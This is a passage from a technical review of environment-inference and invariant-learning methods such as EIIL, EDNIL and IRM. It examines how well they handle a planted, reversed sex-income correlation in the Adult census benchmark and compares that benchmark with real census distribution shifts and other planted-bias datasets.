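| Neither | 3.75% |

Overall, $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time and $X_2$ matches it 85% of the time. At least two processes could have produced these records from two environments of equal size:

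- $X_1$ is the invariant feature and matches the label 75% of the time everywhere, while $X_2$ matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- $X_2$ is the invariant feature and matches the label 85% of the time everywhere, while $X_1$ matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

A method that receives only the pooled records gets the same input from both processes, so it learns the same model and must be wrong about at least one of them. Environment labels remove the ambiguity, because only one of the two match rates stays constant across environments. Lin and colleagues also prove more generally that for any pooled dataset of this kind, some other process could have produced the same data with different invariant features, including some that were spurious in the original process.

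Colored MNIST follows the process in which $X_1$, the digit's shape, is invariant. To test the other process, Lin and colleagues built a variant called MCOLOR, in which colour is the valid feature and shape matches the label in only 10% of test images. The table gives their test accuracies on both datasets and the average of the two.

| Method | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
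| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% | 47.3% |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2% | 74.2% | 47.7% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% | 42.5% |
| IRM, given the environments | 66.4% | 84.7% | 75.6% |

EIIL learned to use shape on both datasets, with nearly the same training accuracy (72.5% and 74.0%). On average over the two possibilities, it did slightly worse than ERM.

Adult has the same ambiguity. If the label instead recorded membership of a men's sports league, with one record in ten wrong, sex would be the right column to use. Yet its relation to the label could be exactly the same as in the 2022 training set, so a method that rejects sex because of that relation would reject it here too. Sex is the wrong column for predicting income because of the builder's moral judgement and choice of test set, neither of which is in the training data.

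### The reference model decides what EIIL ignores

EIIL treats whatever its reference model relied on as spurious and trains the final classifier to avoid it. Creager and colleagues acknowledge that finding the best partition of the data requires knowing in advance either the spurious feature or a model that uses only that feature.

The full results of their label-noise experiment on Colored MNIST show this dependence. Colour matches the label in 85% of the training images, so shape becomes the stronger cue when label noise falls below 15%.

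| Label noise | Shape matches the label | EIIL on the reversed test set |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | Less than 80% | As good as IRM with the supplied environments, or better |
| 10% to 20% | 80% to 90% | Worse than IRM, better than ERM |
| Below 10% | More than 90% | Fails, while ERM does well |

At low noise, EIIL treats shape as the spurious feature. A colour-only reference model avoids this failure, so the IRM training that follows does not cause it. Creager and colleagues found the same pattern in a synthetic regression problem, where they set by hand how much the reference model relied on the spurious features. EIIL beat IRM with the supplied environments only when that reliance was heavy.

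On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better when the reference model had trained for only one pass through the data. Creager and colleagues suspect that networks learn the background early and the bird later. If so, EIIL depends on the spurious feature being easy to learn as well as informative.

EIIL's experiment on toxic online comments shows that worst-group accuracy can improve even when the method hasn't found the groups. The team tuned the reference model along with everything else, and the best choice was a constant classifier, which gives every comment the same answer. Its errors are all the comments with the other label, so the two environments EIIL inferred were the toxic and non-toxic comments. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, not far below the 69.8% of a method that knew which comments mentioned the sensitive groups. The team also used group labels when it chose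 settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data.

### Why confounded Adult is a favourable case

Knowing someone's subgroup provides about 0.04 bits of information about income in the original training file, about 0.48 bits in the 2022 training set, and about 0.61 bits in the 2021 set. A yes-or-no prediction that is right for 80% of the people in every cell, roughly the level of IRM with oracle environments, provides about 0.26 bits on the 2022 training data. The planted cue is therefore nearly twice as informative as that prediction in that set.

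Sex is also a single column with two values, which makes it about as easy to learn as any feature can be. Confounded Adult thus resembles the high-noise end of the Colored MNIST sweep, where methods that assume the strongest cue is spurious do well. A high score at planted rates of 0.9 or 0.94 is evidence that a method works in this case, but very weak evidence that it would work on a dataset whose strongest cue is one the model should use.

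Even a strong spurious cue does not guarantee that EIIL will outperform ERM. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, built three-class datasets of graphs. Each graph combined two pieces, one with a stable link to the label and one with a spurious link. When the stable link had a strength of 0.7 and the spurious link 0.9, EIIL reached 39.7% accuracy and ERM 42.7%. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.9, both reached about 51%.

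### Where the missing knowledge could come from

Lin and colleagues propose using auxiliary information: an extra variable $Z$, such as the time or place at which each record was collected. Their method, ZIN, assigns records to $K$ environments using $Z$ alone. It looks for the assignment that maximizes the bracketed penalty below, while the main model minimizes the whole expression:

$$\mathcal{R}(\omega,\Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\mathcal{R}_k(\omega,\Phi) - \mathcal{R}_k(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

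Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the average loss, $\mathcal{R}_k$ is the part from environment $k$, $\Phi$ extracts features and $\omega$ is the shared classifier. The bracket measures how much the loss in environment $k$ would fall if that environment had its own classifier, $\omega_k$.

Confounded Adult has no obvious candidate for $Z$. The resampling depends only on subgroup and income, so no other column records where the planted link is stronger or weaker. Someone building the benchmark could add one, such as an invented "survey round" with planted rates of 0.95 and 0.05 in one half of the data and 0.85 and 0.15 in the other. Huang and colleagues object that collecting and checking such information takes human effort, which environment inference is supposed to save.

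Chen, Bian and colleagues try to do without auxiliary information by assuming that the invariant and spurious parts are never equally correlated with the label in any environment. They say that this resolves Lin's counterexample, but the assumption as stated does not, because $X_2$ is the stronger feature in every environment of both processes, so someone still has to know whether the stronger feature is the invariant one.

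#### Is EDNIL different?

EDNIL also starts from an ordinary trained model, but Huang and colleagues report that its results on Waterbirds stayed steady when they changed how long that model trained. On Colored MNIST, they fixed the label noise at 20% and raised the share of images whose colour disagrees with the label from 10% to 30%. EIIL failed as colour became less predictive, while EDNIL stayed close to IRM with oracle environments.

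This is the best evidence that a method can do more than reject the strongest cue, since colour is less reliable than shape at the weak end of the sweep. But the impossibility result still applies. When colour disagrees with the label in 20% of images, colour and shape each match it 80% of the time, and exchanging the two would leave all the match rates unchanged. If EDNIL still rejects colour at that point, the preference must come from how colour and shape appear in the images. Rejecting the simpler feature may help on Adult, where sex is as simple a feature as colour, but it would be harmful if the simpler feature were the valid one. Huang and colleagues did not test that case.

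#### Better use of a biased reference model

Repeated inference, which retrains the reference model on the larger inferred environment, strengthens any bias the model already has. Mishra and Liu say this assumes that the spurious feature is more informative about the label than the causal one, and acknowledge that this may be hard to check in practice. In one version of their digits-on-photographs dataset, about 15% of the training images had an unusual background. ERM did best there, and both EIIL and its repeated version did worse than IRM with the supplied environments.

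Chen, Xiong and colleagues add falsity exposure to their label balance criterion, which means that no informative part of the spurious features may keep the same relation to the label in every group. Their method, SCILL, splits the data into groups by the reference model's score until the score no longer predicts the label within a group. It then weights the records so that each group has the same share of every label.

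On digits with misleading colours and patches, SCILL reached 62.5% accuracy with settings tuned on ordinary validation data, while EIIL and ERM both scored 50.6%. Tuning on data from the test distribution raised accuracy to 67.5% for SCILL, 63.6% for EIIL and 54.5% for ERM. EIIL therefore beat ERM only when tuning used information about the test distribution.

SCILL's guarantee assumes a reference model that uses only spurious features, so the method makes better use of knowledge about which features are spurious but doesn't provide it. For a task on pairs of sentences, the researchers supplied that knowledge by building the reference model on hand-crafted features of syntax. On confounded Adult, a reference model that used only sex would give SCILL two groups, men and women. SCILL's weights would then make high income equally common in both, which is the same as balancing the data by sex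 and income. SCILL might well do better than EIIL there, but only because its reference model was already limited to sex.

#### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods still require a guess about which feature is spurious, but at a different step. Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, describe the problem as circular, because recognizing a spurious correlation requires good environments, which can't be built without knowing what is spurious. Their method learns which changes to apply to the training data, such as rotating an image or altering its colours, and treats each change as an environment, but the user chooses the family of changes. On Adult, the natural choice would be to swap "male" with "female" and "husband" with "wife", and a user who chose this would already have identified sex as the unwanted feature.

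*A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) infers environments with K-means clustering, which assumes that the relevant environments form visible clusters. *Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) instead chooses the assignment that gives the lowest training loss. That can work for trajectories of physical systems, but applied directly to a two-class problem, it would favour splitting the data by label, because a constant prediction would then be correct for every example in each environment. EDNIL needs its label independence loss to prevent this split.

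Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that even unlimited data from multiple environments can leave the invariant features unidentifiable if the environments do not differ in their spurious features. They also show that, under a computational hardness assumption, exhaustive search can solve some problems that no efficient algorithm can. This hardness result matters little for choosing among Adult's 14 columns, because they have only 16,384 possible subsets.

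Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring diversity by how much each feature's correlation with the label varies between environments, then taking the median over features. On Adult, the median would mostly reflect columns other than sex. The correlation between sex and income is +1 or −1 in each of the four oracle environments, but a user would have to know to look at the sex column to see this.

Another recent check could be misleading here. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) requires at least one feature to provide 0.05 nats (about 0.07 bits) of information about the environment, on the grounds that the invariance penalty would otherwise have no effect. But in the two-way split of the 2022 data by sex, 90% of men and 90% of women belong to the larger environment, so sex provides no information about the environment. The split is still very effective at exposing a model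 that relies on sex, because the relation between sex and income differs between the environments.

### Varying the planted strength

One way to find out how much a method depends on a dominant cue is to weaken the planted correlation in steps, down to Adult's original rates. The original rate of high income for women, about 11%, is already close to the planted 10%, so this mostly means lowering the men's rate from 90% to about 30%. With women fixed at 10%, the steps look like this:

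| Men with high income | All records with high income | Information from sex about income |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 0.48 bits |
| 70% | 50% | 0.26 bits |
| 50% | 37% | 0.12 bits |
| 30% | 23% | 0.04 bits |

The last run should use each subgroup's exact original rate. Every run can use the same test file, with accuracy in each cell weighted to give the balanced score. Settings should be chosen on training data at every step, because tuning on data with the correlation reversed would reveal which cue to reject.

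Around the 70% row, sex stops being clearly more informative than the other columns combined. A method that only rejects the strongest cue should then start to discard education, occupation or marital status, and its AUC within each subgroup would fall below ERM's. A method that keeps rejecting sex should keep that AUC close to ERM's at every step, while making errors at similar rates for men and women.

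EIIL will probably struggle at the original rates. If its reference model correctly classifies 60% of high earners and 93% of low earners, for an overall accuracy of 85%, then about 64% of the people it misclassifies have high incomes, compared with 17% of those it classifies correctly. Splitting people by the model's errors therefore partly splits them by income. Chen, Xiong and colleagues observed a similar imbalance on real sentence pairs, where one label was 2.87 times as common as the other in one of EIIL's groups and only 0.17 times as common in the second group.

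### Planting a correlation in education

The other check gives a method a strong cue that it ought to use. A university degree is a reasonable candidate, at least for a user who considers education a fair basis for predicting income. The builder can recreate Lin's example on Adult with sex as $X_2$ and having a degree as $X_1$. "Man" and "degree" each count as matching a high income, and the four shares in the table of pooled records determine how many rows to draw from each combination of sex, degree and income.

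Each method trains once on these data and then faces two test sets. In one, sex matches the label only 10% of the time, while a degree still matches it 75% of the time. In the other, sex still matches 85% of the time and a degree only 10%. Simple rules would score as follows:

| Rule | Sex reversed | Degree reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Predict from sex alone | 10% | 85% |
| Predict from degree alone | 75% | 10% |

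A model could do moderately well on both by ignoring sex and education and using occupation and hours, so the comparison should include a baseline trained in the ordinary way without the sex, relationship and education columns. A method that correctly identifies sex as the spurious feature should beat this baseline when the correlation between sex and income is reversed, because it can still use education.

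The builder should then swap the two strengths, so that having a degree matches the label 85% of the time and sex matches it 75% of the time, and train again. A method that rejects the strongest cue will now reject the degree, and it will do badly on the test set where only sex is reversed. If a method rejects sex both times, the strength of the cue cannot be the reason. The reason might instead be how the columns enter the network, since sex has two values and education has many. Replacing the education columns with a single yes-or-no column for a degree would test that explanation.

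## Comparing the planted reversal with real shifts and other planted biases

Every variant of confounded Adult combines the same 1994 survey answers with an artificial change designed by its builder. A method's score may depend on quirks of those records or on the artificial change. Testing the method on newer census data, real differences between places and other planted biases can help to tell which.

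### The $50,000 threshold

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced UCI Adult to an annual supplement of the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 US households. They rebuilt the dataset from that source with 49,531 records, slightly more than the original 48,842. Their version keeps each person's income in dollars, so researchers can change the threshold between high and low incomes.

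"Retiring Adult: New Datasets for Fair Machine Learning" found that the usual $50,000 income threshold is extreme. The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, and $50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. Models trained on UCI Adult therefore look unusually accurate for these two groups. A logistic regression was right for 85% of all people, 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, but predicting "low income" for every woman in the file would be right about 89% of the time.

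Ding and colleagues then varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy far more near $25,000 than near $50,000, and the trade-offs between fairness criteria also changed. At high thresholds, so few people counted as high earners that the error bars were too wide to compare methods usefully.

Resampling replaces the original rates of high income, but the income threshold still determines how many different people each cell contains. If a lower threshold put 40% of Black women in the high-income class, a test file of the usual size would have about 300 high-income Black women instead of 30, and each one's weight in the 2021 reversed test set would fall from 23.5 to 2.35. Lowering the threshold can therefore provide most of the benefit of a larger dataset while still using the 1994 data.

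### Replacement census tasks

Ding and colleagues also built five new prediction tasks from the American Community Survey (ACS), which goes to about 3.5 million US households a year. The table describes the national data for 2018. The last two columns give the accuracy of always predicting the more common label and of gradient-boosted decision trees, a strong standard method for tabular data.

| Task | What the model predicts | Records | Constant answer | Boosted trees |
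|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | 1,599,229 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance, among people under 65 with low incomes | 1,127,446 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address a year ago, ages 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Employment, ages 16 to 90 | 2,320,013 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | Commute longer than 20 minutes | 1,428,642 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

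ACSIncome is the natural replacement for Adult. It has about 33 times as many records, and 37% of them are for people with high incomes. Even if high-income Black women were as rare in it as in Adult, it would contain about 3,900 of them, enough to fill their cell in a reversed test set without duplicating records. Anyone building a benchmark from ACSIncome would need to check whether its relationship column reveals sex, as Adult's does.

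ACSMobility is a poor choice for a planted reversal because predictions from its other columns are barely better than always guessing the same label. A model that correctly ignored the planted cue would have little left to use. The other columns in ACSEmployment are much more predictive.

More data will not remove the original disparities. Boosted trees correctly classified a larger share of white high earners than of Black high earners, by 11.5 percentage points on the rebuilt 1994 data and 14.8 points on ACSIncome.

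Researchers still use the old records alongside the new ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of how to detect harmful shifts, uses 14 test datasets, including the 1994 census data and a shift between states in ACS data.

### How income models fare under real shifts

Each ACS task has 255 versions, one for each of five years in each of the 50 states and Puerto Rico. Ding and colleagues trained income models in one state, tested them in the others, and found that both accuracy and demographic parity could rise or fall. Changes over time were milder. A model trained on 2014 data lost a little accuracy by 2018, while its gap in positive predictions between white and Black people stayed almost constant. Ding and colleagues left open how well IRM would perform across states.

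Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested IRM and 18 other methods on 15 tasks with real shifts. One task is to predict whether an employed adult earns at least $56,000, with training and test data from different regions of the country. The best standard model lost only 1.25 percentage points on the new regions, even though the team had included only tasks with a statistically significant loss. Some other tasks had much larger drops, including 14.5 points for predicting public health insurance when the test population differed in disability status.

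No method consistently beat standard boosted trees. Methods designed for robustness narrowed the gap between familiar and new data mainly by doing worse on familiar data. Across all tasks and models, accuracy on the two kinds of data rose together, with a correlation of 0.81. Part of that correlation must come from differences in task difficulty. On Confounded Adult, by contrast, ERM has the best matched score and the worst reversed score.

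Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea behind invariant learning more directly. For 14 of the TableShift tasks and two others, they sorted the columns by their likely effect on the outcome. For income, they judged 4 of 23 columns to be clearly causal and 15 to be at least arguably causal. They then trained the same range of models on the causal columns, on the arguably causal columns and on all the columns.

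Within the error bars, models trained on every column were the most accurate on all 16 tasks, in both the original domain and the new one. Models trained on only the clearly causal columns often did little more than predict the majority label. IRM and four related methods need several training domains, so they could run on only eight of the tasks. On those eight, they never improved on a standard model trained on the arguably causal columns.

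Both studies chose settings by accuracy on held-out data from the original domain. On confounded Adult, this favours models that rely on sex, so better tuning might have helped IRM. The problem matters less for the comparison of column sets, because no setting lets a model use a column that the researchers have removed.

#### Which kind of shift is common

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations. The most common shifts were changes in the relation between people's characteristics and the outcome. This contradicts one possible explanation for the earlier results, that real shifts mostly change only who is in the data. The study also found that the underlying model and its settings mattered more to distributionally robust methods than the range of shifts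 those methods were set to guard against.

The WhyShift test collection includes ACS income data, and its page on PyPI, the Python package index, shows how to load the data by state and year. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) attributes $Y|X$ shifts in tabular data, which are changes in how the label depends on the features, to missing variables and hidden confounders. The paper's 7,650 shifts match the total for three ACS tasks with 2,550 ordered pairs of 51 places each, so 2,550 of them would be income shifts.

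In TableShift, by contrast, Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy losses correlated at about 0.7 with changes in the overall share of positive labels and had no clear link to changes in the relation between features and label. The two studies use different datasets and measures, so they do not settle how common each kind of shift is. Confounded Adult combines both kinds of shift unless the builder holds the share of high incomes constant.

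### Whether a full reversal ever happens

Income differences between US regions are much milder than the planted reversal. On the 2022 version, ERM loses 51.7 points between the matched and reversed test sets. It would lose 1.25 points if the share of people who fit the planted correlation fell only from 90% to about 88%.

This comparison does not prove that sex and income have the same relation everywhere. A model trained on ordinary income data relies on sex much less than one trained on confounded Adult, so a reversal would reduce its accuracy less. Tabulating the share of men and women above the income threshold in each of the 255 versions of ACSIncome would test the relation directly. A few places might have a narrow gap or even a slight reversal, but a change from 90% of men and 10% of women above the threshold to the opposite would not happen without a radical change in society.

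Reversals are more plausible where an institution responds to a feature the model uses. Nastl and Hardt mention predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a task where causal methods may help. In hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma can appear less likely to die because doctors treat them more intensively. A model that learned this relation could dangerously underestimate the risk for asthma patients who stay at home.

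#### When reweighting changes the best guess

Nastl and Hardt suggest a reason why models that used every column did so well. They write that if each domain is a positive reweighting of the others, the most accurate possible classifier in one is also the most accurate in the rest.

Confounded Adult shows that this claim needs a further condition. Its training and test sets are positive reweightings of nearly the same distribution, yet the best guess for the same man can change from high income to low between them. Either of two conditions would make the claim hold, but Confounded Adult meets neither. The first is that the weights depend only on the features, because people with the same record then keep the same chance of high income. The second is that the features determine the label completely.

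Readers deciding whether the benchmark resembles their own problem could therefore ask how people enter their data. If a lender opens a branch in a region with older customers, its new data may be close to a reweighting by features. If it keeps records only of women who defaulted and men who repaid, selection depends on the outcome, and a model that uses every column could fail badly.

### The case for testing an extreme shift

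A mild shift, like the one in Adult's original test file, barely penalizes reliance on sex. A loss of 1.25 points also makes it hard to distinguish good methods from bad ones. Nastl and Hardt's synthetic experiments support using stronger shifts, since causal features gave the best accuracy in a new domain only when the shift was large.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) tests IRM on three text datasets, each with three ways of creating a misleading cue, one of which is selection. When the cue reversed, IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On data like the training data, it trailed ERM by 2.2 to 11.7 points. This is compatible with the disappointing results on real tabular shifts, where IRM loses performance by ignoring useful information and no reversal offsets the loss.

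If a user cares only about average accuracy, and the only possible futures are the matched and reversed test sets of 2022, EDNIL is a better choice than ERM only when the chance of a full reversal exceeds about 24%. Few people predicting incomes would think a reversal that likely. Someone who objects on moral grounds to using sex as a predictor has a reason to accept lower average accuracy anyway, and can still use the reversed test as an audit.

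### Other planted biases

Several teams have planted correlations in other data, or in Adult by other means. Their designs control things that confounded Adult leaves to vary.

#### Reddy and colleagues: scarcity and visibility

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021) made a set of digit images labelled as even or odd. The sensitive attribute is the background colour, blue or red, and a small box in the top left or top right is a less visible cue. They could set the link between each cue and the label separately, and always tested on balanced data.

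For Adult, they used age as the sensitive attribute and moved the cut-off between younger and older people. In their correlated setting, the disadvantaged age group makes up 6% of high earners and 36% of low earners. If a quarter of people have high incomes, as in the original file, the high-income rate is about 5% in that group and 33% in the other. Moving the cut-off can only expose a link already in the data, so it cannot produce rates close to 10% and 90%. The researchers acknowledge that they could not reproduce on Adult the extreme settings they used on image data.

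The images also make it possible to separate the effects of scarcity from those of imbalance. In one experiment, one group had 25 images for every 24,975 in the other, and this ratio stayed fixed as the dataset grew by a factor of up to 1,000. An ordinary network gained little from the extra images, while one trained with a fairness method improved. Confounded Adult cannot support this experiment because some of its cells contain too few distinct people, but a version built from ACSIncome could.

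The scores are optimistic because Reddy and colleagues report the best test result for each metric across all settings. A method's accuracy and its fairness score may therefore come from different models.

#### Adragna and colleagues: constant label shares

*Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) plants a reversal in online news comments. Creager and Zemel, who also worked on Adult-Confounded, are co-authors. The model must predict whether a comment is toxic, and the misleading cue is whether the comment concerns a particular group, such as Muslims. The cue matches the toxicity label in 80% of comments in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% at test.

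In every environment, half of the comments are toxic and half mention the group. A classifier that always gives the same answer therefore scores 50% in each environment, but it can score about 65% on the reversed Adult test set.

The table gives the published accuracies. The balanced scores are this text's own estimates, read off the straight line between the other two.

| Group mentioned | Matched, ERM / IRM | Reversed, ERM / IRM | Balanced (estimated), ERM / IRM |
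|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 85.3 / 80.6 | 48.2 / 58.1 | 68 / 70 |
| Muslims | 84.7 / 81.1 | 48.6 / 57.0 | 68 / 70 |
| LGBTQ people | 84.4 / 78.7 | 55.7 / 60.5 | 71 / 70 |
| Neurodiverse people | 83.0 / 80.3 | 63.0 / 62.5 | 74 / 72 |

IRM gains up to ten points on reversed data but at most about two on balanced data, and it does worse for two of the groups. Most of its advantage comes from making fewer errors on one kind of comment and more on the other. The 2022 Adult results are stronger on balanced data, where EDNIL and oracle IRM both beat ERM by about 12 points.

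Adragna and colleagues also varied how easily a model could detect the cue. Adding a column indicating whether a comment mentioned Black people cut ERM's accuracy under the reversal from 48.2% to 38.8%, but IRM's only from 58.1% to 56.0%. Adult normally includes sex as a column, so a matching experiment would be to remove that column and measure the change in scores.

They also tested what IRM was using instead. When they represented each comment by the average of its word vectors, which hides its length, IRM fell to 50% on both matched and reversed data. When they used the sum, which preserves length, it reached 80.0% on matched data and 62.3% on reversed data. IRM had apparently learned to treat length as a stable sign of toxicity, though length does not make a comment toxic. Retraining on Adult with one column removed at a time could reveal a similar dependence.

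The team chose settings partly by accuracy on the reversed test data, as Creager and colleagues later did for Adult-Confounded. They did discard models that overfitted the training data, because an overfitted ERM model can score near 50% on the reversed set and look better than one that has learned the cue.

#### Kabir and colleagues: an exact correlation at census scale

Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025), in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, studied attacks that use an income model to infer whether people in its training data are married. They planted correlations between marital status and income to see how the link affected the attacks. Adult was too small for such detailed sampling, so they used a newer census dataset with about a million records.

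Their method takes a desired correlation $c$ and a sample size $n$. With equal numbers of married and single people, and equal numbers of high and low earners, the cell sizes are

$$n_{\text{fit}} = \frac{n(1+c)}{4}, \qquad n_{\text{break}} = \frac{n(1-c)}{4}$$

for each of the two cells that fit the correlation and each of the two that break it. A training set of 50,000 with $c = 0.8$ needs 22,500 people in each fitting cell and 2,500 in each of the others. These are the rates of 90% and 10% in the 2022 version of Adult-Confounded. By the same measure, sex and income have a correlation of about 0.22 in the original Adult data, 0.78 in the 2022 training set and 0.87 in the 2021 one. The last two are slightly below 0.8 and 0.88 because Adult has more men than women.

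Kabir and colleagues could also set the correlation separately for men and women, raising it in one group while lowering it in the other. The same technique could plant a link between income and sex that differs by race. Kabir and colleagues did not reverse the correlation at test time, so anyone building such a benchmark would have to add that step.

#### What "10%" means

Papers on planted biases use similar percentages to measure different things. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) uses training sets in which 10% or 90% of the examples contain a misleading pattern, so 10% means a weak bias. In Colored MNIST and confounded Adult, the percentage is how often a cue agrees with the label, so at 10% the cue strongly predicts the opposite label.

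### Whether benchmarks agree on the best method

A method that does best on one planted bias may do badly on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published results for 22 methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. Accuracies on those two benchmarks were negatively correlated across methods.

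They propose three requirements for a useful benchmark. Ordinary training must do much worse on some groups than others, different methods must get different scores, and benchmarks that pose similar difficulties must rank methods similarly. To measure the difficulty that a spurious correlation causes, they compare an ordinary model with one trained on data reweighted by group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

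Both likelihoods are for the worst-performing test group. A high $K$ means that reweighting greatly helps that group. $K$ was 1.32 for Waterbirds and 0.80 for Colored MNIST, but about zero for ImageNetBG, which met none of the three requirements.

Confounded Adult easily meets the first. Bell and colleagues measure it by the standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups, which was 12.7 points on Waterbirds and 35.7 on Colored MNIST. ERM scored 99% on people who fit the 2022 planted correlation and 34% on people who break it, which gives a standard deviation of about 32 points if groups of each kind have similar accuracies. Total accuracies on the reversed set also differ widely between methods, but Bell and colleagues would compare worst-group accuracies, which the published papers do not give.

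Evidence on the third requirement is limited. In the 2022 experiments, ERM, EIIL and EDNIL rank in the same order on reversed Adult as on reversed Colored MNIST, and oracle IRM matches or slightly outperforms EDNIL. But one team ran both experiments, and both reverse a single cue that is strong and easy to learn, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on a dataset with a subtle cue. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) includes datasets that vary in the complexity of both the useful and the misleading feature. Comparing against those would be a more demanding test.

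The choice of training environments can decide whether a reversal is hard. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes adding a third training environment to Colored MNIST. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new environment, standard methods still failed on the reversed test data. When colour disagreed with the label 80% of the time, their worst accuracy came close to their median. If the environments are equal in size, colour agrees with the label in 80% of all training images in the first design and 63% in the second. Shape is right 75% of the time, so it is the better cue for ordinary training only in the second design.

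Bell and colleagues advise users to calculate $K$ for their own data and choose the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. Following this advice gave the best or joint best result on five of eight test datasets. But some of the gains were under one point, and on MetaShift the result was 3.6 points worse than from choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks. Plain resampling and reweighting were among the most consistent methods, which is another reason to include them as baselines on Adult.

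The advice does not yet work for confounded Adult, because Bell and colleagues tested only image and text data and $K$ depends on the underlying model. A $K$ value from a small network trained on census columns is therefore not comparable with one from an image network.

### Running both kinds of test on the same data

ACSIncome makes it possible to compare a planted reversal with a real shift while keeping the columns, the label and the network the same:

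1. Choose several states for training, and set aside some of their residents for testing.
2. Draw a training set with a planted correlation from the remaining residents, with half of the records for women and a high-income rate of one half overall.
3. Train ERM, a reweighted model and the method of interest, then score them on balanced and reversed samples of the people set aside.
4. Train the same three on an unaltered sample from the same states, and score them on other states and a later year.

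If the method needs environments, the builder can vary the planted rate across training states, such as 80% in some and 90% in others. Each state then serves as an environment in both experiments, so the method doesn't need the oracle partition.

Using the same network also makes $K$ comparable between the planted and unaltered data. If $K$ is high for the planted data and close to zero for the unaltered data, a method's success on the reversal is a poor guide to how useful it is across states. The accuracy the method loses to ERM in the last step then matters more to anyone who expects ordinary differences between places.
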